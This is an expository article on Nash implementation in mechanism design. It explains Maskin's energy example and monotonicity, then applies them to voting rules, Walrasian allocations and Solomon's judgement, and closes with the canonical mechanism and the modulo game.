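# Nash Implementation: When a Game's Equilibria Reproduce a Social Choice Rule, and Why Those Equilibria Can Be Fragile

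## What it means for a game to implement a social goal

Nash implementation is a problem in mechanism design, which *Mechanism Design* (Maskin 2007) called the "engineering" side of economic theory. A mechanism designer starts from a desired result and looks for an institution that would produce it, whereas most theorists take an institution as given and predict its results. In Nash implementation, a planner wants an outcome that depends on people's preferences but does not know those preferences, so the planner writes the rules of a game for them to play. The planner succeeds if, whatever the preferences turn out to be, the game's Nash equilibria (the combinations of choices from which no player gains by switching alone) lead to the outcomes the planner would have picked if they had known the preferences, and to no others.

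That text is Eric Maskin's Nobel Prize lecture in economics, and it contains an example small enough to solve by hand.

### An energy authority and two consumers

An authority must choose gas, oil, coal or nuclear power as the single energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mostly about convenience and Bob about safety, but their rankings also depend on how much weight they give to the future. They give it little weight in state 1 and a lot in state 2, where Alice expects technical progress to make nuclear power easy to use and Bob worries about nuclear waste.

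| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants an energy source that both consumers rank first or second. Only oil qualifies in state 1, and only gas in state 2. The authority knows the rankings in the table, but only Alice and Bob know which state they are in.

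The authority could ask Alice and Bob which state is the true one. Suppose it chooses oil if both say "state 1", chooses gas if both say "state 2", and flips a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas in both states, so she always says "state 2", which raises the chance of gas from 0 to one half if Bob says "state 1" and from one half to 1 if he says "state 2". Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore always flips the coin and makes the right choice half the time.

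The trouble is that only oil and gas are on offer, and neither consumer's ranking of those two changes with the state. Nothing Alice or Bob does when choosing between them can depend on the state, so the authority learns nothing. What does change is where coal and nuclear power stand relative to oil and gas. Maskin's second mechanism brings them in. Alice picks Top or Bottom, Bob at the same moment picks Left or Right, and the authority carries out the result:

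| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice plays. If she plays Top, he chooses between oil and coal and prefers oil. If she plays Bottom, he chooses between nuclear power and gas and prefers nuclear power. Given Left, Alice chooses between oil and nuclear power and prefers oil, so she plays Top. The only equilibrium is Top and Left, and the outcome is oil.

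In state 2, Alice plays Bottom whatever Bob does, because she prefers nuclear power to oil if he plays Left and gas to coal if he plays Right. Bob then chooses between nuclear power and gas, and he prefers gas, so he plays Right. The only equilibrium therefore gives gas. The authority gets the outcome it wanted in both states without learning which one held, while Alice and Bob act only on their own preferences.

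Nuclear power is never an equilibrium outcome, but the option of switching to it keeps the players from settling on the outcome meant for the other state. If they played Top and Left in state 2, as they would in state 1, they would get oil, and Alice could switch to Bottom to get nuclear power, her favourite in state 2. She would not make that switch in state 1, where nuclear power is the outcome she likes least. If they played Bottom and Right in state 1, Bob could switch to Left to get nuclear power, which he ranks first in state 1 and last in state 2. Coal only fills the fourth cell, and neither player would switch to it from the correct outcome.

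### The general definitions

*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) defines the terms most of the field uses. A *state* θ is a full description of everyone's preferences over a set *A* of possible outcomes. A *social choice rule* *F* assigns to each state a non-empty set *F*(θ) of outcomes, the ones that count as right in that state. If *F*(θ) always has exactly one member, the rule is a *social choice function*. The authority's rule is a social choice function, with *F*(state 1) = {oil} and *F*(state 2) = {gas}.

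A *mechanism*, or game form, consists of a set of messages *M*ᵢ for each player *i* and an outcome function *h* that assigns an outcome *h*(*m*) to every profile of messages *m* = (*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ). It becomes a game only when combined with the players' preferences, so the four cells above made two different games, one for each state.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of messages from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. An equivalent definition shortens many proofs in the field. Player *i*'s *attainable set* contains every outcome that *i* can reach by varying his or her own message while the others' messages stay fixed. Player *i*'s *lower contour set* at an outcome *a* in state θ contains every outcome that *i* ranks no higher than *a* in that state. A profile *m* is a Nash equilibrium in θ exactly when each player's attainable set lies inside that player's lower contour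 set at *h*(*m*). At Top and Left, for instance, Alice can attain oil and nuclear power. Her lower contour set at oil is {oil, coal, nuclear} in state 1, which contains both. In state 2 it is only {oil}, which excludes nuclear power, so Top and Left is not an equilibrium in that state.

*Complete information* means that the state is common knowledge among the players. Each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The energy game relies on part of this assumption. In state 1, Left is Bob's best choice whatever Alice does, but Alice's best choice depends on his, since she would do better with Bottom if he played Right. She plays Top because she knows Bob's ranking and can work out that he will play Left.

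In *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, Maskin (2011) observes that every use of Nash equilibrium assumes that players do the best they can given their forecasts of one another, and that those forecasts are correct. The second assumption is more demanding. Maskin gives a game with three choices per player and only one equilibrium, where any outcome is nonetheless consistent with both players being rational and knowing each other to be rational. He still thinks that mechanism design is about the most favourable setting for Nash equilibrium. The designer writes the rules, so the players know what game they are in (unlike, say, rival car makers), and the designer can look for rules with only one equilibrium. This defence is fair as far as the rules go, but it gives no reason to think that the players know each other's preferences, which complete information also requires.

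Let *N*(θ) be the set of Nash equilibria in state θ. A mechanism *fully implements* *F* if *h*(*N*(θ)) = *F*(θ) in every state, meaning that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes *F* selects. It *weakly implements* *F* if every state has at least one equilibrium and all equilibrium outcomes are among those *F* selects, though some selected outcomes may never arise. For example, if a rule selects both oil and gas in some state, a mechanism that always leads to oil there could still weakly implement the rule. For a social choice function, the two notions coincide. More generally, a mechanism that weakly implements a rule fully implements the narrower rule that keeps only the outcomes the mechanism reaches in equilibrium.

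### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

Both notions rule out bad equilibria, which is most of the difficulty. *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) splits the task in two. The first part, incentive compatibility, requires that every right outcome result from some equilibrium. The second, which Palfrey calls uniqueness, requires that no equilibrium produce a wrong outcome, though several equilibria may produce right ones. With complete information and at least three players, the first part is very easy to satisfy.

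Palfrey proves this with what he calls the agreement mechanism. Each player reports the state, meaning everyone's preferences. If all the reports agree, or all but one do, the planner applies the social choice function to the state on which they agree. Otherwise, the planner imposes an outcome fixed in advance. If everyone else tells the truth, a player who lies doesn't change the outcome, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

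The proof works for any social choice function, even one that gives people the outcome they all like least, which ought to arouse suspicion. It also works if everyone reports the same false state. A player who switches to the truth is again a lone dissenter and doesn't change the outcome, so every unanimous report is an equilibrium in every state.

Suppose a third consumer, Carol, joins the energy problem, and the authority follows the state that at least two of the three report. If state 2 holds but all three report state 1, the authority picks oil, the wrong outcome. Even if all three prefer gas, none of them can change the outcome by changing only their own report.

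Players might settle on the truth anyway, since it stands out among the possible reports. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, sees some appeal in this because truth-telling is like a focal point, which should make such equilibria easier to learn. But in the agreement mechanism, only indifference keeps the players truthful, and some may have a reason to lie. Bob prefers oil to gas in state 2. If Carol does too, they can both report "state 1", and the authority will ignore Alice's honest report. This is also an equilibrium, and it is sturdier than the honest one because Bob and Carol would each lose by switching back to the truth.

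Natural mechanisms can have bad equilibria too. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the public introduction to the prize that Maskin shared, gives the example of the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids. Double auctions tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade. The revelation principle lets a theorist search for good mechanisms among those in which participants are asked for the truth. It does not solve this problem, because it guarantees only that telling the truth is one equilibrium.

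Even the agreement mechanism fails with two players. If Alice reports one state and Bob another, the planner cannot tell which of them deviated. Maskin remarks in his lecture that going from two people to three usually makes economic problems harder but makes implementation easier, because a lone deviator then stands out against the others. The energy mechanism works with two players, but it relies on how their particular rankings change.

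### Who the planner is, and why the rules stay fixed

Implementation theory is for planners who do not know which outcome is best. A government that knew which public projects were best could simply enact them by law. Palfrey explains that theorists usually assume the planner knows which states and outcomes are possible but cannot verify the true state, even afterwards.

The planner may be a government deciding on highways or a seller designing an auction. Maskin suggests that for elections the planner is the framers of the constitution, who fixed the procedure in advance. There may also be no separate planner. A home owner and a contractor who agree on a renovation write their own mechanism, which is the contract. In Serrano's example, both will know how many days the plumber failed to turn up and how many calls the contractor made to find a suitable one. A court could not establish these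 facts. It enforces the contract based on what it can verify, so the contract has to induce the two parties to act on the facts it cannot verify.

Complete information is also most believable in this last case, since two people who have spent months on the same building site may well know the same facts, while millions of citizens do not know each other's views on highways. Maskin and Sjostrom say that a reader who doubts that incompletely informed players would reach a Nash equilibrium can treat the results from Maskin's paper onwards as the logical implications of assuming complete information.

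A planner who has watched the game might be tempted to use what he learned and depart from the announced rules. Serrano illustrates this with the judgement of Solomon, an example he takes from Glazer and Ma (1989). Ann and Beth both claim a baby, and Solomon wants to give it to its mother. He asks each of them who the mother is. If they name the same woman, she gets the baby; if they disagree, he cuts it in half. The true mother would rather let the other woman have the baby than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die.

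Suppose Ann is the mother. Whatever Ann says, Beth does better by naming herself. If Ann names Beth, Beth gets the baby, and if Ann names herself, Beth at least keeps her from getting it. Ann can then either name herself and have the baby cut in half or name Beth and save its life, so she names Beth. The only equilibrium of the announced game therefore gives the baby to the wrong woman. Solomon got the right result because "he cheated", as Serrano puts it, by breaking his own rule and giving Ann the child when she gave way.

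Solomon's trick could work only by surprise. Had Beth known that the woman who gave way would get the baby, she would probably have wept as well, and Solomon would not have learned who the mother was. Similarly, if players expect any planner to revise the rules after reading their messages, they choose their messages with the revised rules in mind, and those rules are then the real mechanism. Implementation theory therefore treats the rules as binding, like those of a constitution or an enforceable contract. Players can also undermine the rules. Some mechanisms deter deviations with outcomes that are bad for everybody, but Maskin and Sjostrom point out that these mechanisms stop working if the players can renegotiate the bad outcome afterwards.

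### Where the theory came from

The modern theory grew out of a dispute in the 1930s over central planning. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that planning could match markets and even improve on them, Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises held that it could not come close, and neither side defined its terms carefully. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in general terms in 1960 and introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, found a scheme of taxes and public spending whose equilibria are Pareto optimal (no change could help someone without hurting someone else), even though consumers can understate what they want. Maskin asked which social choice rules in general have a mechanism that implements them. According to Corona Ramon (2016), he worked on the question for most of a year at Cambridge before he saw that the key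 was a property called monotonicity, and his friend Karl Vind suggested a simpler way to state it. Maskin presented the paper in Paris in June 1977, and it circulated as a working paper for two decades before it appeared in print as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), by which time economists had long been building on it. Maskin (1985), in *The Theory of Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, surveyed the early results, and Jackson (2001), in *A crash course in implementation theory*, and the 2002 handbook chapter by Maskin and Sjostrom cover the much larger literature that followed.

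## Monotonicity: the test every implementable rule must pass

The energy mechanism works because Alice and Bob each change their minds about nuclear power between the two states. Maskin found that a mechanism can implement a rule only if a similar reversal occurs whenever the rule drops an outcome between one state and another. At least one person must prefer some alternative to that outcome in the second state that they did not prefer to it in the first. Economists call this condition monotonicity.

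### The condition and the proof

An outcome *a* *falls* in a player's ranking between states θ and θ′ if there is some outcome *b* that the player ranks no higher than *a* in θ but strictly above *a* in θ′. A social choice rule *F* is *monotonic* if it never drops an outcome that has fallen in nobody's ranking. Write *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) for player *i*'s lower contour set at *a* in θ. The condition is then:

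> If *a* ∈ *F*(θ) and *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ⊆ *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ′) for every player *i*, then *a* ∈ *F*(θ′).

The contrapositive is logically equivalent and often easier to use:

> If *a* ∈ *F*(θ) but *a* ∉ *F*(θ′), then some player *i* ranks some outcome *b* no higher than *a* in θ but strictly above *a* in θ′.

Palfrey calls *i* the test agent and *b* the test alternative. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* also calls *i* the "whistle-blower", which fits because this player would gain by deviating if everyone behaved in θ′ as though the state were θ.

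The authority's original rule satisfies monotonicity. When the state changes from 1 to 2, oil falls relative to both coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking, so the rule may drop it. Gas falls relative to the same two in Bob's ranking when the state changes from 2 to 1. Monotonicity allows a rule to keep or drop an outcome that has fallen. An outcome *a* does not fall relative to *b* if a player who used to prefer *a* becomes indifferent between them. This detail matters below.

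To prove that every Nash-implementable rule is monotonic, suppose some mechanism implements *F* and *a* ∈ *F*(θ). The mechanism must then have a Nash equilibrium *m* in state θ with outcome *a*. Since *m* is an equilibrium, every outcome player *i* could attain by changing only their own message lies in *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ). Now let the state change to θ′, and suppose *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Each *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) then lies inside *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ′), and so does everything *i* could attain. Nobody gains by deviating in θ′, so *m* is still an equilibrium. Because the mechanism implements *F*, all its equilibrium outcomes in θ′ belong to *F*(θ′), and therefore *a* ∈ *F*(θ′).

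The proof works for any number of players and any set of messages, so designing a different game does not help. A planner who wants a non-monotonic rule has to assume more about behaviour than Nash equilibrium does, or accept implementing it only approximately.

If everyone's lower contour set at *a* is the same in two states, applying the condition in both directions shows that a monotonic rule must select *a* in both or in neither. So whether the rule selects *a* can depend only on which outcomes each person ranks no higher than *a*. How people rank the other outcomes against one another can matter only if it changes those sets, a requirement that many familiar rules violate.

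### Two rules that no game can implement

Maskin modifies the energy example so that monotonicity fails. The states now differ only in that coal and nuclear power swap places at the bottom of Alice's ranking.

| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | gas | nuclear |
| Second | oil | oil | oil | oil |
| Third | coal | coal | nuclear | coal |
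| Worst | nuclear | gas | coal | gas |
| Right outcome | oil | | nuclear | |

Oil is right in state 1 but not in state 2, even though it falls in neither person's ranking. Suppose a mechanism had an equilibrium in state 1 that led to oil. Bob would have no reason to deviate from that equilibrium in state 2, because his ranking is the same. Alice would deviate only if she could get gas, the one outcome she prefers to oil in state 2. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so she would already have deviated there. The equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium in state 2, where it leads to oil even though the authority wants nuclear power.

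Solomon's problem has the same structure. When Ann is the mother, the right outcome is to give her the baby. If Beth is the mother, Ann still ranks getting the baby first. Beth, who as an impostor preferred cutting the baby in half to giving it to Ann, now prefers giving it to Ann. That outcome has fallen in nobody's ranking and has risen in Beth's, so a monotonic rule would still have to give Ann the baby. Solomon's rule gives it to Beth, so the rule is not monotonic and, as Serrano points out, no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium.

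### Voting rules

A small example in Jackson's survey shows that most familiar voting rules fail monotonicity. Three voters rank candidates *a*, *b* and *c* from best to worst as *abc*, *cab* and *bca*, so each candidate has one first place, one second and one third. Plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places, gives a three-way tie. The Borda count, which awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, also gives a tie, with six points each.

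Now the last voter changes from *bca* to *cba*. Candidate *c* wins under plurality rule with two first places, and also under Borda, where the scores become 6 for *a*, 5 for *b* and 7 for *c*. But *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking, because the last voter still puts *a* at the bottom and has only swapped *b* and *c*. A monotonic rule would have to keep *a* among the winners, so neither plurality rule nor Borda is monotonic.

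After the change, two out of three voters rank *c* first, and most people would say that *c* should win alone, so the failure of plurality and Borda seems reasonable. Under monotonicity, a rule cannot drop *a* merely because a rival has gained support at the expense of a third candidate, but voting rules are meant to compare rivals' support. The Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by their results in pairwise majority votes, also fails monotonicity on the same rankings.

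The example depends on a cycle: before the change, majorities preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so every candidate lost to another. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats or ties with every other in pairwise votes, and many voting rules select the Condorcet winners whenever there are any. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) shows that these rules are monotonic if a Condorcet winner always exists, but not if voters may have any rankings. The first result is easy to see when rankings are strict, because if no voter moves another candidate above a Condorcet winner, that winner keeps every vote in every pairwise contest. A planner who could rule out cycles beforehand could therefore use these rules without losing monotonicity.

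The problem also disappears when there are only two options. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between *x* and *y* by majority and nobody is indifferent. If *x* wins and then doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, everyone who preferred *x* still does, and there is no third option whose supporters could switch to *y*, so *x* wins again.

Two other rules pass the test for any number of options. The *weak Pareto rule* selects every outcome for which no alternative is strictly better for everybody. Suppose it selects *a* in θ, and *a* does not fall in anyone's ranking between θ and θ′. If everyone strictly preferred some *b* to *a* in θ′, they would also have done so in θ, and the rule would not have selected *a*. The *individually rational rule* selects every outcome that nobody ranks below a fixed status quo. If it selects *a*, the status quo lies in everyone's lower contour set at *a*, and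 stays there if those sets only grow.

Neither rule compares the support for different outcomes, and both are permissive. When nobody is indifferent, the weak Pareto rule selects any outcome that even one person ranks first. Implementing it rules out waste but settles very little about who gets what. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) describes Maskin's condition as prohibitive when all preferences are possible, and proposes a variant that restricts a rule only when outcomes it did *not* select lose support. Several rules that respect Condorcet winners satisfy the variant. In Jackson's example, the variant would impose no restriction because all three candidates were already winners. But it is a condition for resisting manipulation and cannot replace monotonicity in the proof above.

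### Competitive markets

A *Walrasian* allocation is one that a competitive market could reach. The consumers' bundles together use no more than the economy has, and at some set of prices each consumer's bundle is the best he or she can afford. The Walrasian rule selects all such allocations.

In a numerical example from Serrano, Alice and Bob consume bread and wine. Alice starts with 3 units of bread and 9 of wine, and Bob starts with 9 of bread and 3 of wine. Alice's utility is bread × wine in both states. Bob's is the same in the first state but bread² × wine in the second, where he cares more about bread. In the first state, the goods trade one for one and each consumer ends with 6 units of each good. In the second, bread costs 13/9 as much as wine, and Bob ends with more bread and less wine than in the first state.

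The equal split is therefore right only in the first state, so monotonicity requires that it fall in somebody's ranking when the state changes. It falls in Bob's. In the first state, he prefers his equal share of 6 units of bread and 6 of wine to a bundle of 8 units of bread and 4 of wine (a utility of 36 against 32), but in the second he prefers the other bundle (256 against 216). More generally, a change in tastes tilts a consumer's indifference curve through the old bundle, so some bundle that used to be worse is now better.

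This argument can fail when a consumer has the whole stock of some good. Suppose Alice's utility is bread + 5 × wine, while Bob's is bread² × wine in the first state and bread³ × wine in the second. In the first state, bread costs a third as much as wine. Alice sells all her bread and ends with 10 units of wine. Bob's endowment is worth 6 units of wine. He spends 4 of these on bread and ends with all 12 units of bread and 2 of wine. In the second state he would spend 4.5 on bread at the same price, which would buy 13.5 units. The economy has only 12, so the price of bread must rise and the old allocation is no longer Walrasian.

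Yet the allocation has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to any feasible allocation. Alice's preferences have not changed. If Bob ranked a feasible bundle no higher than his own in the first state, its bread² × wine is at most 12² × 2 = 288. Only 12 units of bread exist, so its bread³ × wine is at most 12 × 288, which is exactly what his own bundle gives him in the second state. He therefore still ranks the other bundle no higher. The only bundles he newly prefers to his own contain more than 12 units of bread, and no feasible mechanism can offer them. The Walrasian rule is therefore not monotonic.

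Restricting what consumers may demand makes the Walrasian rule monotonic. An allocation is *constrained Walrasian* if there are prices at which each consumer's bundle is the best of those the consumer can afford that contain no more of any good than the whole economy has. Bob's bundle of 12 units of bread and 2 of wine meets this condition in both states. The new rule is monotonic because every bundle a consumer may choose lies in that consumer's lower contour set at the chosen allocation. If these sets lose no bundles when preferences change, the same prices still support the same allocation.

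Maskin and Sjostrom credit *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Maskin, Hurwicz and Postlewaite, 1995) with showing that the constrained Walrasian rule is the smallest monotonic rule containing the Walrasian one, so a planner cannot add fewer allocations and still have a monotonic rule. The additions do little harm, because constrained Walrasian allocations are still Pareto optimal if consumers always want more. Any bundle within the economy's total supply that a consumer would prefer costs more than he or she has.

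Earlier mechanisms by Hurwicz and Schmeidler implemented the Walrasian rule, but only by allowing out-of-equilibrium outcomes that allocated more goods than existed. In the example, such a mechanism could offer Bob 13.5 units of bread, which would serve as the missing test alternative. Postlewaite and Wettstein (1989) constructed a game that never allocates more goods than exist and whose equilibria give exactly the constrained Walrasian allocations in every exchange economy. Their game is also continuous, so a small change in a message changes the outcome only slightly, and the game works even if players can misrepresent what they own.

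This repair is often unnecessary. If everyone starts with some of every good and nobody can do without any of them, each consumer ends with a positive amount of each good, so nobody holds the whole stock of any good. Palfrey notes that if preferences are also smooth, the Walrasian rule is monotonic without the repair. Monotonicity can be even easier to satisfy for contracts between a buyer and a seller. Economists often assume that a higher cost always makes the seller ask more for an extra unit, and that a higher valuation always makes the buyer willing to pay more for it. Any change in cost or valuation then produces a preference reversal around every contract with some trade, so monotonicity restricts the rule only where nothing is sold.

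### Indifference and intensity

The weak Pareto rule allows an outcome even if an alternative would be better for some people and no worse for the rest. The ordinary Pareto criterion excludes such outcomes. Hurwicz and Schmeidler proved in 1978 that no monotonic rule can meet this stricter standard if people may have any preferences, including indifference between outcomes.

The original energy example illustrates a short proof by Maskin and Sjostrom. In state 1 the authority chooses oil, although Alice prefers gas. Now suppose gas rises in Bob's ranking until he is indifferent between gas and oil, and nothing else changes. Switching to gas would help Alice without hurting Bob, so oil is no longer Pareto optimal. But a monotonic rule must keep oil, because oil does not count as having fallen when Bob becomes indifferent. The same can happen to any monotonic rule. In any state where people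 disagree about the best outcome, somebody prefers an alternative to whatever the rule selects, and there is another state in which everyone who objected to that alternative is indifferent between the two.

The theorem depends on indifference, because if all rankings are strict, the two Pareto criteria coincide and the Pareto rule is monotonic. Serrano uses "efficiency" for both the criterion that passes and the one that Hurwicz and Schmeidler showed to fail, so the two results can look contradictory.

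Allowing indifference restricts rules that must always select a single outcome even more. Suppose such a rule chooses *a* in one state and *b* in another. In a third state, everyone ranks *a* and *b* equal first. Neither outcome has fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity requires the rule to select both, which it cannot do. A monotonic social choice function on the unrestricted domain must therefore choose the same outcome in every state. With strict preferences and three or more outcomes, its choice can vary across states if it follows a dictator's preferences.

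Strict rankings also have a drawback. Under them, a monotonic rule must be Pareto optimal if it always selects an outcome alone when everybody ranks it first. Suppose the rule chose *b* while everyone preferred *a*. If *a* then moved to the top of every ranking, *b* would not fall relative to any other outcome, so monotonicity would require the rule to keep choosing *b*, even though it is supposed to select only *a*. Amartya Sen had shown that Pareto optimality conflicts with even a minimal form of personal liberty, in which at least two people each decide one matter of their own, and Peleg concluded in 1998 that monotonic rules of this kind also violate minimal liberty.

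Monotonicity also excludes rules that depend on more than people's rankings of outcomes. If everyone's ranking is the same in two states, no outcome falls in anyone's ranking between them, so a monotonic rule must select the same outcomes in both. Rules with this property are *ordinal*. Utilitarianism, which selects the outcome with the greatest sum of utilities, is not ordinal. Suppose Alice gets a utility of 3 from gas and 2 from oil, while Bob gets 1 from gas and 5 from oil. Oil wins by 7 to 4. If Alice's utility from gas were 9 instead, gas would win by 10 to 7, though both rankings would be the same. Alice and Bob would have the same reasons to choose one message over another in both states, so any game would have the same equilibria in both.

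Serrano proves this for every solution concept that depends on preferences and not on the numbers used to represent them, so replacing Nash equilibrium with a refinement doesn't make the utilitarian rule implementable. Lotteries help only in part: the risk Alice would take for a chance of gas shows how strongly she prefers it to oil, relative to her other preferences. But her choices can't show how her gain compares with Bob's loss, because multiplying all her utilities by ten leaves her choices among lotteries unchanged, even though it can change which option the utilitarian rule selects.

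A planner can instead build a common scale from the rankings. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person ranks no higher, and then choose the policy that gives the worse-off of two people the highest score. This rule is ordinal but not monotonic, as an example with four options shows. Suppose Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear power, while Bob ranks nuclear power first, then coal, gas and oil. With four points for first place down to one for last, the lower of the two scores is 2 for both gas and coal and 1 for the others, so gas and coal tie. If Alice then moves coal above oil, coal's lower score rises to 3 and it wins alone. Gas loses even though it has not fallen in either person's ranking. As in Jackson's election, an outcome loses because a rival has improved against a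 third one. Echenique and Núñez implement their rule with a game in which the two people take turns, using a stronger equilibrium concept than Nash's.

### The largest monotonic part of a rule

A planner whose rule is not monotonic might settle for weak implementation. This amounts to fully implementing a narrower rule, which must itself be monotonic. Maskin and Sjostrom show how to find the best candidate. They keep an outcome *a* in state θ only if *F* selects *a* in θ and in every other state where *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking compared with θ. The outcomes that remain form the set *F*\*(θ).

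If *F*\*(θ) is non-empty in every state, *F*\* is a monotonic rule. Suppose *a* belongs to *F*\*(θ) and does not fall between θ and θ′. Any state in which *a* has not fallen since θ′ is also one in which it has not fallen since θ, so *F* selects *a* there. Therefore *a* belongs to *F*\*(θ′). *F*\* is also the largest monotonic rule inside *F*. If a monotonic rule inside *F* selects *a* in θ, it must also select *a* in every state where *a* has not fallen since θ. *F* then selects *a* in all those states too, so *a* belongs to *F*\*(θ). Hence, if *F*\* is empty in even one state, the planner cannot implement *F* even weakly. If there are at least three players and *F* also satisfies Maskin's second condition, no veto power, the planner can weakly implement *F* whenever *F*\* is non-empty in every state.

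In the modified energy example, the procedure removes oil, the only right outcome in state 1, and leaves nothing for that state. If the authority were also willing to accept gas in both states, the procedure would keep gas in both, and the authority could impose it. For the Walrasian rule, removing allocations does not help in the example where Bob buys all the bread, because that allocation is the only Walrasian one in its state, so the planner has to enlarge the rule instead, as the constrained Walrasian rule does.

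Breaking ties does not make plurality, Borda or Copeland monotonic either. When the rankings are *abc*, *cab* and *bca*, the procedure removes all three candidates. It removes *a* because *c* would win alone if the third voter switched to *cba*, *b* because *a* would win alone if the second voter switched to *acb*, and *c* because *b* would win alone if the first voter switched to *bac*. In each case, the voter who switches ranks the removed candidate last both before and after. So whichever candidate a tie-break picked would have to lose under another set of rankings, even though that candidate had not fallen in any voter's ranking.

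## Maskin's mechanism and the exact conditions for success

Monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation but not sufficient. The main theorem of *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* adds a second condition, *no veto power*, which requires the rule to select any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first (alone or tied). With three or more players, every rule that satisfies both conditions has a mechanism that fully implements it. Maskin proved this with a single construction, now called the canonical mechanism, that works for every such rule.

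### The canonical mechanism

Each of the *n* players announces an outcome, a state and an integer from 1 to *n*. Announcing a state means reporting every player's preferences. In Maskin and Sjostrom's version, the planner then distinguishes three cases.

1. *Consensus.* If all players announce the same outcome *a* and the same state θ, and *a* is right in θ, the planner carries out *a*.
2. *A single dissenter.* If all players except *j* announce such a pair (*a*, θ), the planner looks at the outcome *b* that *j* announces. If *j* ranks *b* no higher than *a* in the announced state θ, the planner carries out *b*. Otherwise the outcome remains *a*.
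3. *Everything else.* The planner adds up the integers, divides by *n*, and carries out the outcome announced by the player whose number equals the remainder (player *n* if the remainder is 0).

Economists call the last case the *modulo game*. With three players, if players 2 and 3 announce the integers 2 and 3, player 1 can win by announcing 2, because the sum is 7 and the remainder is 1. Bochet (2006), in *Nash implementation with lottery mechanisms*, instead states the mechanism with an *integer game*, in which players may announce any whole number and the highest number wins. Both devices have attracted much criticism, but in the proof each ensures that any player, given what the others announce, can win and so get his or her favourite outcome.

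Maskin's mechanism differs from Palfrey's agreement mechanism in how it treats a single dissenter. Palfrey's planner ignores a lone dissenter, so every unanimous lie is an equilibrium. In Maskin's mechanism, the planner grants the dissenter's request, but only if the dissenter would gain nothing from it according to what everyone else has announced. If the others are telling the truth, the dissenter does gain nothing, so a truthful consensus is an equilibrium. If they are lying, the dissenter may gain from making the request.

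### Why the two conditions suffice

Let θ\* be the true state. The proof first shows that every outcome *a* in *F*(θ\*) is an equilibrium outcome. Suppose all players announce *a* and θ\*. A player who deviates alone can only get outcomes that he or she ranks no higher than *a* in θ\*. Since θ\* is the true state, nobody gains by deviating.

We must still show that no equilibrium has a wrong outcome. Suppose first that, in equilibrium, all players agree on *a* and on some state θ, which may differ from the true state θ\*. Each player *i* could get any outcome in the lower contour set *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) by asking for it. Since nobody gains by deviating, *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) must lie inside *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ\*) for every player. This is the premise of monotonicity, so *a* is right in θ\* as well.

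Now suppose there is an equilibrium with a single dissenter. Each of the other players could start the modulo game by announcing something new, and could then win it. They refrain only if they already have their favourite outcome. So at least *n* − 1 players rank the outcome first, and by no veto power the rule selects it. In the third case every player could win the modulo game, so all *n* must already have their favourite outcome, and the rule again selects it. Bochet points out that this last step needs only *unanimity*, the weaker condition that a rule selects whatever everybody ranks first. The proof needs the full strength of no veto power only when there is a single dissenter.

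Maskin's 1977 paper stated the theorem without a complete proof. Maskin and Sjostrom credit Williams, Repullo and Saijo with the first rigorous proofs, published between 1986 and 1988. Saijo also reduced what the players have to report, so that each announces only a ranking for themselves and one for a single neighbour. Even so, Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic and that one would look for much simpler ones in applications. The canonical mechanism is designed only to establish which rules are implementable.

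### A false consensus in a majority vote

Three voters choose between *x* and *y* by majority, and nobody is indifferent. Majority rule between two options is monotonic, and it satisfies the no-veto-power condition because an outcome that two of the three voters rank first has a majority.

Suppose only voter 1 prefers *x*, so *y* is the right outcome, but all three voters announce *x* and the state "voters 1 and 2 prefer *x*". The planner would carry out *x*, because it would be the right outcome in that state. Any voter can dissent and ask for *y*.

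| | Announced favourite | True favourite | Planner's response to a request for *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *x* | *x* | granted |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | granted |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *y* | refused |

Voter 3 would like *y*, but the planner refuses. Voter 3 also prefers *y* in the announced state and would ask for it whether or not the others were telling the truth, so the request is no evidence against them. But if the announced state were true, voter 2 would prefer *x* and have no reason to ask for *y*. The planner therefore grants voter 2's request, voter 2 gains, and the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

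Play would not settle there either, because voter 1 could respond by starting the modulo game and winning *x*. The theorem identifies the points where nobody wants to move, such as a consensus on *y* and the true state, but it does not show how players would get from a false consensus to one of them.

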